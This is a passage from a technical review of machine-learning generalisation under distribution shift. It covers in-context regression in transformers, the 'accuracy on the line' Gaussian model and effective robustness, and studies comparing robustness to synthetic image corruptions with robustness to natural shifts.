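In the second experiment, half of the training tasks come from U_s and half from U_⊥. The layer now learns to project onto the combined space, which has 2r dimensions and contains every subspace between the two. Longer prompts can therefore make the error arbitrarily small at every angle. With r = 5 and no noise, the theorem guarantees an error below 0.5 once training and test prompts have 100 examples each. The result extends to more than two perpendicular subspaces, but the guarantee then requires longer prompts.

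The tasks in between have zero probability in training (in the limit where the subspaces are exactly flat), yet the layer solves them because each is a sum of tasks from the two subspaces. For example, a layer trained on tasks along a north–south line and an east–west line can solve a northeast task, but it would fail on a vertical one. In Kwon and colleagues' main experiments, the two subspaces cover 10 of 20 dimensions, so the layer would ignore any part of a task in the other 10.

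Both results held in a small transformer of the GPT-2 type when it was given enough examples. It had 6 layers and a width of 128, which is half the layers and a sixth of the width of the smallest GPT-2 that OpenAI released. When trained on one subspace, it had the error that the formula predicts, and when trained on both, it had almost no error at any angle. The pattern also appeared with curves. A transformer trained only on multiples of one cosine function failed on mixtures of three cosines, but one trained on multiples of each cosine separately handled the mixtures.

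Kwon and colleagues suggest that this explains earlier reports of transformers solving unfamiliar tasks. In one report, the training tasks had the same variance in all five dimensions, and the test tasks came from a stretched and rotated distribution. The training tasks already spanned the whole space, so the test tasks involved no new directions.

### How varied must the training tasks be?

Goddard and colleagues trained 12 transformers, each on a wider range of tasks than the last. Each task is a vector of length 1 in ten dimensions, which can be pictured as a point on a globe. The training tasks came only from within an angle φ of the north pole, with φ rising from 15 to 180 degrees in steps of 15. The test tasks came from narrow bands at other angles, including one next to the south pole.

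Below a threshold of about 120 degrees, the transformers did well on tasks from the training region and worse elsewhere. Above it, they did about equally well everywhere. Label noise with a variance of 0.25 raised the threshold to about 135 degrees. The threshold stayed near 120 degrees for networks of 2, 3 and 10 layers, and for problems with as few as three dimensions.

In ten dimensions, about 94% of all tasks on the sphere lie within 120 degrees of the pole, compared with 75% in three dimensions. The transformer therefore generalises from most of the task space to a small remainder, although that remainder contains the tasks least like those in training. The threshold hardly changed between dimensions, so the angle seems to matter more than the share of tasks covered.

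These results are difficult to explain by the span of the training tasks alone, because even a small cap around the pole contains vectors that span the whole space. In a model that predicts x_queryᵀA times the average of yᵢxᵢ, with A a fixed matrix, the squared error depends on the tasks only through the average of wwᵀ. Since w and −w give the same wwᵀ, this average is the same for the half sphere and the full sphere, and so is the best A. A linear layer of this form would therefore do equally well on both halves after training on one. Goddard and colleagues' transformers did not, so Kwon and colleagues' theory must leave out something that deeper networks learn.

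The transformers probably learn a preference for familiar tasks, which can also help them. With few examples in the prompt, the specialised transformers beat least squares on tasks from their training region. The theoretically best predictor for that region would be even more specialised, since it would never guess a w outside the region. Transformers trained on wide enough regions do better than this predictor on distant tasks because they have not learned the training distribution perfectly.

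The number of distinct training tasks also matters. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 more models on 4 to 2,048 tasks each. With too few tasks, a model memorised them and failed on new ones even inside the training region. With many tasks from a narrow region, it handled new tasks only inside that region. It needed both many tasks and a wide region to handle tasks everywhere. When they restricted the inputs instead of the tasks, they found a similar but noisier change near 105 degrees. They suggest that too little variety in the training inputs may explain why Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023) saw transformers fail under input shifts.

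More training on the same data can make a transformer less accurate on shifted prompts. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, a transformer also had to estimate the noise in the labels. During training, tasks with positive weights always had certain noise levels, and tasks with negative weights had others. The test swapped the pairing. Accuracy on the swapped prompts rose to about 80% in the first 20,000 training steps and then fell, while accuracy on unshifted prompts stayed at its peak. The model increasingly inferred the noise from the sign of the weights instead of the evidence in the prompt.

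### Do these results describe language models?

Kwon and colleagues attribute the in-context abilities of large language models to the diversity of their training data, but they did not test this on text. They cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who experimented on language data and concluded that in-context learning can generally solve only tasks from the training distribution. Goddard and colleagues say more cautiously that their results "may help explain" how language models handle new tasks.

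Transformers have also failed in some tests on simple functions. According to Goddard and colleagues, Hill and colleagues (2025) found that transformers fail on regression tasks perpendicular to all their training tasks, which agrees with the formula for a single subspace at 90 degrees. Yadlowsky and colleagues (2023) found that transformers mostly failed when the relation between inputs and labels changed, even after training on diverse tasks, so diversity helps only if it covers the right kind of variation.

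A language model may also use its examples differently from a transformer trained on Gaussian inputs. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Min and colleagues that altering the labels in a prompt does little harm to in-context learning. Min and colleagues argue that the examples mainly indicate the kind of text and the possible labels. A model can use this information if it has already learned the task, as it probably has with film reviews. In the Gaussian tests, the labels are the only source of information about w, so altering them at random would make the task impossible. The two kinds of experiment may therefore measure different abilities, although both are called in-context learning.

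Even if the same mechanism is at work, nobody knows how to measure the angle between two language tasks, such as translating a contract and summarising it. Goddard and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to define similarity outside simple problems. Without such a measure, one can attribute any failure on text to a lack of diversity in training, and any success to the task lying within the training span.

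## Can a Gaussian model explain accuracy on real images?

Images are easier to study than language tasks because researchers can test thousands of classifiers on two sets of photographs and compare the scores. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) did this with more than 3,000 models, found a regular pattern, and explained it with two Gaussian clouds. The explanation also predicts when the pattern should disappear, and the paper tested one such prediction on real photographs. This is some of the best evidence that a Gaussian toy model can predict something about real data.

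### Accuracies on a line

In one test, Miller and colleagues trained 1,060 models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and cats. They measured each model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs not used in training (in-distribution accuracy) and on CIFAR-10.2, a set of new photographs that other researchers later gathered in nearly the same way (out-of-distribution accuracy). When they plotted out-of-distribution accuracy against in-distribution accuracy, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line, which accounted for 99.7% of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy (R² = 0.997).

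The line is straightest after a probit transformation, written Φ⁻¹, which converts each accuracy into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 97.7% becomes about 2 and 99.9% becomes about 3, so improving from 97.7% to 99.9% counts about as much as improving from 50% to 84%.

Plotted against each other, the models' accuracies on the two distributions formed a narrow line, below the diagonal where they would be equal. Older theory only limits the difference between the two accuracies to some measure of distance between the distributions, which would allow the points to scatter across a wide band. Nearest-neighbour classifiers fell on the same line as modern neural networks. Changing a model's settings, stopping its training early or giving it as little as 1% of the data moved it along the same line.

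The fit was nearly as good for new photographs matched to those in ImageNet, a much larger collection (0.996), and for satellite images taken years after the training images (0.984). It was worse for images from wildlife cameras in new locations, at 0.88 for models pretrained on ImageNet and 0.54 for models trained from scratch.

### Two clouds and a random direction

The Gaussian model has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The inputs in each class form a round cloud, N(yμ, σ²I), so the two centres are μ and −μ. The shift changes the centre and the spread:

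μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ,

where Δ is a vector of length 1 in a random direction. An α below 1 brings the classes closer together, β sets how far they move in the random direction, and γ stretches or shrinks both clouds. The classes move in opposite directions, because the second centre is always the negative of the first. This is usually a conditional shift, since the log-odds of the positive class at a given x change from 2μᵀx/σ² to 2μ′ᵀx/σ′².

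A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θᵀx. For points in the positive class, θᵀx follows a bell curve with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ|θ|, and the classifier is right whenever θᵀx is positive. The negative class is a mirror image, so

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = θᵀμ / (σ|θ|).

Putting μ′ and σ′ into the same formula gives the accuracy after the shift:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (β/γσ) · (θᵀΔ/|θ|).

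The first term is a straight line whose slope, α/γ, is the same for every classifier. The second term could push classifiers off the line by different amounts. It contains the cosine of the angle between the weights and the random direction, which is typically about 1/√d in d dimensions. A random direction in a large space is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so this value falls from 0.71 in two dimensions to 0.003 in 100,000.

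Suppose α = 0.7 and γ = 1. An accuracy of 90% is 1.28 on the probit scale, and 0.7 times 1.28 is 0.90, which corresponds to 81.5%. Similarly, 70% becomes 64.3% and 99% becomes 94.8%. If β = 0.5 and σ = 1, the random direction has little effect in 100,000 dimensions, and the classifier that started at 90% ends within about 0.1 points of 81.5% with 95% probability. In two dimensions it could end anywhere from 65% to 92%, so the result of a two-dimensional test depends heavily on which direction the experimenter chose.

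Miller and colleagues simulated the model in 100,000 dimensions with these values of α, β and γ. The linear classifiers followed the predicted line. Nearest neighbours and random forests also followed it, although the theorem doesn't cover them.

### Effective robustness

The line provides a baseline for judging robustness. In the example above, one model falls from 90% to 81.5% and another from 99% to 94.8%. The second loses about half as many points, but both do as well as the line predicts. Effective robustness is a model's out-of-distribution accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its in-distribution accuracy. It is zero for both models, and would be 3.5 points for a model that fell from 90% to only 85%. Miller and colleagues take the idea from Taori and colleagues (2020).

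Effective robustness avoids one fault of the degradation rate, which ranked classifiers close to guessing as the most robust. In the Gaussian model, random guessing is 50% accurate before and after the shift, so its effective robustness is zero.

A useless change can still raise effective robustness. If the model that falls from 99% to 94.8% guesses at random on half of its inputs, its accuracy becomes 74.5% before the shift and 72.4% after it. The line predicts 67.8% after the shift, so the damaged model has gained more than 4 points of effective robustness. Miller and colleagues point out this problem and recommend always reporting both accuracies.

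### A prediction about noise

The straight line depends on the shape of the clouds. Suppose the covariance matrix within each class is Σ, and the shift adds round noise with variance τ² in every direction. The covariance becomes Σ + τ²I, which divides a classifier's probit accuracy by

√(1 + τ²|θ|² / (θᵀΣθ)).

Unless Σ is also a multiple of the identity, this number depends on the classifier's weights, so no single line fits all classifiers. But if the noise covariance is a multiple of the data covariance, cΣ, the divisor is √(1 + c) for every classifier, so one line fits them all.

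For example, suppose one input has a standard deviation of 1 and another has 0.1, and a classifier can reach 90% accuracy using either input alone. Adding round noise, with a variance of 1 in each input, reduces accuracy to 82% using the first input and 55% using the second. Adding noise that matches the data, with variances of 1 and 0.01, reduces both to 82%.

Photographs are far from round in this sense. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so photographs vary much more in their broad areas of light and dark than in their fine detail. Round noise therefore obscures the fine detail first, and a classifier that relies on that detail should lose more accuracy than one that doesn't.

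Miller and colleagues added two kinds of Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 test photographs and tested the same collection of models on both. The two kinds had similar strength, but one was isotropic and the other had the same covariance as the photographs. The linear fit had an R² of 0.44 with isotropic noise and 0.93 with covariance-matched noise, as the theory had suggested.

The poor fit with round noise was one of the puzzles the theory was meant to explain, so only the result with matched noise was a new prediction. That result is still good evidence that the shape of the noise matters, because little else differed between the two tests, but it comes from one collection of photographs. The theory also predicts a slope of 1/√(1 + c) for matched noise, and comparing that with the fitted slope would be a stricter test than R².

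The theorem covers only two classes and linear classifiers, whereas CIFAR-10 has ten classes and most of the tested models are not linear. In the theorem, the line always passes through 50% on both axes, but lines fitted to real data can be higher or lower. Accuracies on CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog also fell almost exactly on a line (0.990), and Miller and colleagues acknowledge that a full theory would have to explain why fog and newly collected photographs preserve the line when isotropic noise doesn't. They also don't know why the same kinds of image damage gave straighter lines on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

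### When the shift is no longer random

The random direction Δ matters little only if the classifier's weights are unrelated to it. An adversary who knows the weights can choose the direction that lowers accuracy most. In another simulation, Miller and colleagues moved the class centres directly against one classifier's weights. A vector only 3% as long as the random one was enough to move classifiers off the line, especially the targeted one.

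Pretraining on other data can also create a relationship between the weights and the shift, in this case a helpful one. In the simulation, adding 50 or 100 training examples from a distribution close to the shifted one raised accuracy on the shifted data and lowered it on the original data. On real images, models pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images stayed on the usual line, but on the wildlife photographs they followed a different one. ImageNet models applied to CIFAR-10 without further training were above the usual line.

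The clearest exception was Camelyon17, a data set for detecting tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on the hospitals they were trained on scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on a new one. The linear fit had an R² of only 0.40. Averaging ten training runs of each model gave 0.39, so random variation between training runs doesn't explain the scatter.

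Hospitals stain tissue differently, and training on images with randomly altered colours raised R² to 0.77. Averaging ten runs then raised it to 0.95, but all of these models had high in-distribution accuracy, so the line was tested only over a narrow range. The Gaussian model may explain why altering the colours helped. A change of stain moves every image in a few particular directions, which would affect models differently depending on how much they rely on colour. Training with altered colours makes them all rely on it less.

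The test images also come from only ten slides, so many of them are similar. To test the effect of this similarity, Miller and colleagues built test sets of airplanes and cats from a few photographs, each altered many times. The line fitted very poorly with one or two distinct photographs per class and much better with 100 or more. Training on only two distinct photographs per class weakened the fit much less, with an R² of 0.89. Part of the scatter on Camelyon17 may therefore come from having too few independent test images.

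### When better models do worse

Later research found conditions under which the line slopes downwards, so that models with higher in-distribution accuracy have lower out-of-distribution accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studies a linear classifier whose inputs include many features irrelevant to the label. The shift changes only these features, so a perfect classifier would not be affected. But a classifier has to give weight to irrelevant features to memorise mislabelled training examples.

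Sanyal and colleagues' theorem assumes that the shift tends to push against these weights. In Miller and colleagues' model, the pushes have random signs and mostly cancel out. With 10,000 equal weights and equal pushes, the total is about 100 times a single push if the signs are random, but 10,000 times if the signs are all the same. Sanyal and colleagues argue that some alignment is likely in practice, and that even slight alignment is enough when there are many features. More training data can make the problem worse because it includes more mislabelled examples for the model to memorise.

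The researchers trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was misleadingly correlated with the label. When they also corrupted each label with a probability of one half and the models memorised the corrupted labels, the line sloped downwards. It sloped upwards when the labels were clean and, less clearly, when the models did not fully memorise the corrupted ones. This corruption rate is very high, and the researchers had deliberately strengthened the misleading correlation, so the experiment shows that a reversal is possible but not that it is common.

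A feature that predicts the label in training but not elsewhere is called spurious. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that sees cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand, and concludes that any animal on grass is a cow. If the new photographs also show cows on grass, this mistake doesn't lower the model's accuracy on them. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a shift exposes such shortcuts, and show that the upward line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading test sets they examined still show the line. A good fit may therefore mean that the shortcuts still work on the test set, so it is weak evidence that the models don't use them.

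A strong correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can also hide failures within a single test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched existing test sets for groups of images on which better models did worse. On 71,433 chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86, but on a selected group of 55,000 of them it was −0.60. Similar groups made up 25% of the images from one hospital in Camelyon17 and 40% from another, but only 6% of a separate set of sketches.

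A search for negative correlations will tend to find some by chance. To guard against this, the images were chosen using one set of models and the correlation was measured on others. It was still negative, even when the two sets had different architectures. The correlation stayed positive for random groups of images and was near zero for the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the negative correlation.

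A correlation gives the direction of an effect but not its size, so 77% of the X-rays can have a negative correlation while the whole set has a strongly positive one. If a better model lost 1 point of accuracy on that 77% and gained 10 points on the rest, its overall accuracy would still rise by about 1.5 points. The loss may therefore be small for the average patient in the group but still matter for some. In the X-ray data, models that improved overall did worse on patients with certain conditions, including an enlarged central chest.

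Effective robustness on one test set may also be a poor predictor of effective robustness on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tests how well OLMo2, a language model, judges whether one sentence follows from another. After removing the effect of in-distribution accuracy, it finds no clear pattern in the correlations between scores on different out-of-distribution tests.

### Scoring image models with Gaussian noise

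*What Would Gauss Say About Representations?* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents SynBench, which scores pretrained image models using Gaussian data instead of photographs. It measures how well a model preserves a difference between two Gaussian clouds, and does not simulate a shift between training and test data.

The method draws photograph-sized inputs, each with about 150,000 pixel values, from N(μ, I) and N(−μ, I), where μ is the same for every pixel. To a person, both classes would look like static. One class is brighter than average by at most 0.013 standard deviations per value, and the other is darker by the same amount. Because this difference is present in every pixel value, the best possible classifier can still be nearly 100% accurate. Ko and colleagues vary the distance between the classes so that the best possible accuracy ranges from about 54% to almost 100%.

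They then feed the static into a pretrained model and collect its representations, the lists of numbers it computes from each image. They fit a Gaussian to each class of representations and calculate the best linear boundary. For each correctly classified point, they measure the margin, the smallest change that would flip the prediction, relative to the distance between the classes. The score compares these margins with the theoretical ones for the original inputs, over a range of required accuracies. A score of 1 means the representations match the theoretical reference, and a score near 0 means the model lost nearly all the separation.

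Ko and colleagues compared SynBench scores with the models' average accuracy on 27 real tasks. The correlation was 0.79 with 2,048 synthetic examples, 0.89 with 8,192 and above 0.9 with 32,768. Accuracy on two altered or unusually difficult versions of ImageNet correlated less with that average, at 0.64 and 0.57. Two simpler measures calculated from the same synthetic data also exceeded 0.9 at the largest sample size, so SynBench's main advantage over them is that it needs fewer examples.

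These correlations are uncertain because the paper compares only ten models. Even if all ten were included, a correlation of 0.79 would be consistent with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.95. It is also unclear why the method works. It makes sense for an image model to ignore a tiny change in brightness, so losing the difference between the clouds isn't necessarily a defect.

The method also ranked two models in the wrong order. It gave ViT-B/16, a medium-sized image transformer, a score of 0.33 and the larger ViT-L/16 only 0.26. The larger model was more accurate on all three real data sets that Ko and colleagues checked, including CIFAR-10 (98.0% against 95.0%) and a small version of ImageNet (86.6% against 74.7%).

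Ko and colleagues traced the error to the round covariance of the static. When they used a covariance that correlated nearby pixels, as in photographs, the two models tied at 0.18. The larger model ranked higher once the boundary also had to withstand small changes to the representations. Similarly, in Miller and colleagues' noise experiment, matching the covariance of real photographs brought the results closer to the theory. But Ko and colleagues chose the new covariance after seeing the wrong ranking and checked it against the same three data sets, so it still needs testing on others.

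## Does robustness to synthetic image changes carry over to natural ones?

Rotating a photograph differs from rotating a Gaussian cloud. To a classifier, a photograph is a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. Turning the photograph by 90 degrees reorders those values, which is a special rotation of the space that leaves the object recognisable to a person. A random rotation of the space would mix every pixel with every other and produce something like static.

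Some synthetic image changes match those made to Gaussian inputs. Adding the same amount to every pixel value is a translation, and raising the contrast is a kind of scaling, but simulated fog and snow are neither. In both the image and Gaussian tests, researchers can set how much the data change while keeping everything else fixed. Photographs also undergo natural shifts, so researchers can test the same models on synthetic and natural changes and compare the results. These comparisons provide most of the direct evidence on whether robustness to synthetic changes carries over to natural ones.

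### A dispute about ImageNet

The best-known synthetic test, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet photographs, including noise, blur, artificial snow and heavy compression, at five strengths each. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) examines whether models that withstand such damage also do well on unaltered photographs from new sources. The study tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of the models, 86 came from attempts to improve robustness and 30 were trained on much more data than usual. The natural shifts included video frames and ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set.

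A model's effective robustness is its accuracy on altered or new images beyond what its score on ordinary ImageNet photographs would predict. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Extra training data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, and its effect was small. In the best case it reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5, and one model trained on 300 million images showed no improvement.

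A change that makes a model worse can also raise its effective robustness, so Taori and colleagues compared each treated model with its untreated version. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but those built on ResNet-50, a standard network, were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than a ResNet-50 with ordinary training.

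In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) found natural shifts on which synthetic training did help. Their test set, ImageNet-R, contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. They trained a ResNet-50 with two kinds of augmentation (random changes to the training images). AugMix layers simple distortions, and DeepAugment passes each image through a second network whose weights have been scrambled. Using both reduced the error on renditions from 63.9% to 53.2%. The error on ordinary photographs of the same classes barely changed, from 7.9% to 8.0%, so the gain did not come from a general improvement in accuracy.

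They also gathered 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. The same training reduced the error on these by 7 points, from 58.7% to 51.7%, compared with 20 points on simulated blur, from 65% to 45%. AugMix alone reduced the error by 4.3 points on the real photographs and 11 points on simulated blur. Both improvements carried over to real photographs, but they were two to three times larger on simulated blur.

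The augmentation made almost no difference on other natural shifts. Classifiers trained on North American shopfronts had an error of 27.2% on similar images and 56.7% on French shopfronts. AugMix reduced the error on French shopfronts to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. French shopfronts differ in their architecture, which neither method imitates.

The two groups disagree less than it seems. Taori and colleagues also analysed the renditions, and attributed 11.2 points of effective robustness there to the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix. Training that makes a model less dependent on texture helps little on ImageNetV2, because its photographs have much the same textures as the originals. It helps more with paintings and embroideries, which lack the usual textures. Whether synthetic robustness carries over therefore depends a great deal on the natural shift being tested.

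### Correlated scores and transferred gains

In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) tried to build a synthetic test that would better predict natural robustness. They sorted 40 corruptions into six groups, including blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions, by measuring how much training on one corruption helped with another. The best tests drew equally on all six groups. Over five natural test sets, their average correlation with natural robustness was 0.748, compared with 0.702 for ImageNet-C. This improvement is small relative to the uncertainty, because with only 21 models a measured correlation of 0.7 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. ImageNet-C still predicted robustness on ImageNetV2 better, with a correlation of 0.857 against 0.785.

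The 0.857 is much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, although both numbers compare image corruptions with ImageNetV2. This may be because Laugros and colleagues correlated the points of accuracy that each model lost, without removing the part that its ordinary accuracy predicts. Better models tend to lose fewer points under both shifts, which is enough to produce a high correlation. Laugros and colleagues said they had checked that the models' ordinary accuracies were comparable, but the models range from the small ResNet-18 to a far larger network pretrained on a huge collection of web images.

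A small calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model's synthetic score is q + s and its natural score is q + n. Here q is the model's general quality, and s and n are strengths specific to each test and unrelated to each other. The correlation between the scores is

Var(q) / √[(Var(q) + Var(s)) · (Var(q) + Var(n))].

If q has a standard deviation of 5 points, and s and n each have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, the correlation between the synthetic and natural scores is 0.76. But a training method that raised s by 10 points would not raise the natural score, and subtracting q from both scores would reduce the correlation to zero.

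Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) also found a correlation of 0.76 in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They tested models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. All the models had trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. The researchers applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at medium strength to other Cityscapes images, and compared the models' scores on these images with their scores on real photographs taken at night and in rain, snow and fog.

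| Synthetic change | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers do not need to photograph real bad weather. This conclusion is too strong, because they correlated raw scores without adjusting for accuracy on undamaged images. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Taori and colleagues. A raw correlation can help someone choose the existing model that will probably do best in snow, but it is much less useful to someone who plans to improve a model by training it on artificial snow.

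General quality may not explain everything in the table, since it should also help in fog and at night, where the correlations are weak. The strong result for snow could be partly specific to snow, but we would need to compare effective robustness to tell. A corruption's name is a poor guide to which natural condition it predicts. Artificial frost, which is a picture of frost laid over the image, predicted scores in real fog better than artificial fog did. The standard brightness corruption, used as a substitute for night, makes images lighter rather than darker.

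Djolonga, Yung and colleagues compared 39 models in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*. A model's average robustness score had a correlation of 0.73 with its accuracy on 19 new tasks after brief retraining. The correlation fell to 0.12 when the researchers subtracted ImageNet accuracy from the robustness score.

A correlation that survives the adjustment still does not guarantee that a gain will transfer. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to a few single corruptions, such as brightness changes and Gaussian blur, predicted natural robustness better than robustness to most other corruptions did. But models trained on those few corruptions were not substantially more robust on newly collected photographs. The direct test is to train one version of a model with the synthetic change and another without it, then compare them on natural images, as Basart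 and colleagues did.

### When training on synthetic changes helps

Researchers who train models on distorted images normally leave out the exact corruptions used in the test. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this precaution is not enough. Overlaying several slightly shifted copies of a picture produces an image that looks like motion blur. Models trained on such overlays did much better on motion blur, although it was never in their training data.

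Mintun and colleagues measured how closely a training distortion resembled a test corruption by comparing how each changed the features that a neural network computes from an image. They then trained models on 512 combinations of simple distortions. For 12 of 15 corruptions, a model's error was clearly lower when at least one of its training distortions was close to the corruption. Even a small share of similar training examples was enough to lower the error.

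They then built a second test, ImageNet-C̄, from ten new corruptions that were as unlike those of ImageNet-C as possible. A model with ordinary training had similar error rates on both tests, 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on ImageNet-C̄. The table shows how many percentage points each special training method cut from those rates.

| Training method | Reduction in error on ImageNet-C | Reduction on the dissimilar corruptions |
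|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, lost nearly all of its benefit on the new test. AugMix and DeepAugment, which use a wider range of distortions, kept more than half of their benefit. The figures for the combined method are less exact because Mintun and colleagues used an already trained model with different training settings. Robust models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, so the new test was not simply harder.

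Mintun and colleagues suggest that resemblance could also explain the dispute over ImageNet, if the synthetic changes looked more like the natural ones in one study than in the other. They did not test this on natural images, but the results for blur, renditions and French shopfronts fit the idea.

In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six data sets. Four contained simple controlled images, such as coloured shapes, and the other two were the Camelyon17 tumour images and wildlife-camera photographs. Augmentation helped when it imitated the attribute that changed. Random colour changes were essential on two of the simple data sets but reduced accuracy on the tumour images. Miller and colleagues had found that altered colours made models' accuracies on the tumour images easier to predict,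 though not necessarily higher.

The simple data sets were also unreliable for choosing a method. When the test images had attribute values missing from the training data, pretraining on ImageNet did best on the simple sets but on neither of the real ones. On the tumour images, the best results came from augmentation or DANN, a method that trains a network to ignore which hospital an image came from. On the wildlife photographs, a change of architecture worked best.

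*Towards Robust Semantic Correspondence* (2025) reports a more favourable result for matching points between photographs, such as the left ear of one cat and the left ear of another. The training method that did best on synthetic corruptions also did best on naturally degraded photographs, where it raised the score from 62.8 to 64.5. Two popular augmentations, AugMix and AutoAugment, lowered the score to 61.0 and 57.5 when used on their own.

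### Moving, resizing and turning objects

Djolonga and colleagues also built the image test that most resembles translation, scaling and rotation. They cut 614 objects out of photographs, pasted them onto 867 natural backgrounds, and varied one property at a time. The objects appeared at 441 positions, in 100 sizes and at 18 angles, for a total of 611,608 images. Researchers can use these to test, for example, whether a model fails on small objects or on tilted ones. Natural photographs rarely allow this because size, angle and background change together.

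Pretraining on more images made accuracy more even across positions, sizes and angles, and the effect was stronger in the larger of two networks. More data and longer training also cut that network's error on most other robustness tests, natural ones included, by 20 to 30%. The experiment can't show that one improvement caused the other, since more data could have improved both separately. In the position test, objects near the edge of the picture are also partly cut off, sometimes with only a quarter still visible, so a low score there may come from the missing part rather than the position.

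### Ranking systems in bad weather

Engineers often use a robustness test to choose between two systems, so only the ranking has to carry over. In *Failure or Drift?*, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) checked whether it does for programs that work out a moving camera's path from its video. They compared two learned systems, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, on 115 altered versions of one recorded drive.

Whether DPVO or DROID-SLAM was more accurate depended on how the researchers simulated the damage. When they treated each frame as a flat picture and added noise, blur or brightness, DPVO was more accurate in 30 of 43 comparisons. When they took the depth of the scene into account, so that fog hid distant objects more than near ones, DROID-SLAM was more accurate in all 33. It was also more accurate in 14 of 15 comparisons that combined two effects.

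Thomas and colleagues matched three of these combinations with real drives. In rain, DROID-SLAM's average error was smaller than DPVO's by 18.0 metres in the simulation and 16.4 metres on the real road. It was also smaller in simulated fog, by 2.3 metres, and in the matching real winter conditions, by 5.2 metres. In evening light, DROID-SLAM's error was 5.5 metres smaller in the simulation, but DPVO's was 10.9 metres smaller in the real drives.

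Two correct predictions out of three is weak evidence, because coin flips would get at least two right half the time. The real drives also followed different routes from the simulated one. Even on undamaged recordings, DPVO was much better on one route and DROID-SLAM on another, so the route rather than the light may explain the evening result. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge the differences in route and camera, and regard synthetic damage as a diagnostic tool, not a forecast of errors in use. Repeated runs on the same roads in different weather would be a better test.

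Making synthetic changes look more realistic does not guarantee that robustness to them carries over to natural ones. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for programs that count people in crowds, adjusts its artificial rain and snow until selected image statistics fall within the range typical of real bad weather. The paper points out that this checks only appearance, not whether the programs would rank the same way in real rain and snow.

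### Models trained on the web

Newer image models have trained on enormous web collections that already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so a good score on ImageNet-C may show only that a model has seen such damage before. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *LAION-C*. They computed a network's features for each image collection, fitted a Gaussian to each collection's features, and measured a form of the Wasserstein distance between the Gaussians. ImageNet-C was about 40 units from LAION, a large web collection, while their own test, LAION-C, was about 70 units from it.

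LAION-C uses six deliberately strange distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. Li and colleagues tested 58 image models, whose performance varied much more on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, and the best models matched or beat the best human participants. The distortions have to be strange to be new to the models, but stranger distortions look less like anything a camera would record. Li and colleagues did not test whether success on LAION-C predicts success on natural shifts.

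*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, under 133 kinds and strengths of image damage. On a test of visual perception, strong darkening lowered scores by an average of 1.6 points, while mild glass blur, which a person might barely notice, lowered them by 8.1. The strength setting is therefore a poor guide to difficulty across different kinds of damage. It can be unreliable even within one kind, since Thomas and colleagues found that DROID-SLAM's error fell from 112 to 88 metres as simulated rain went from lightest to heaviest.

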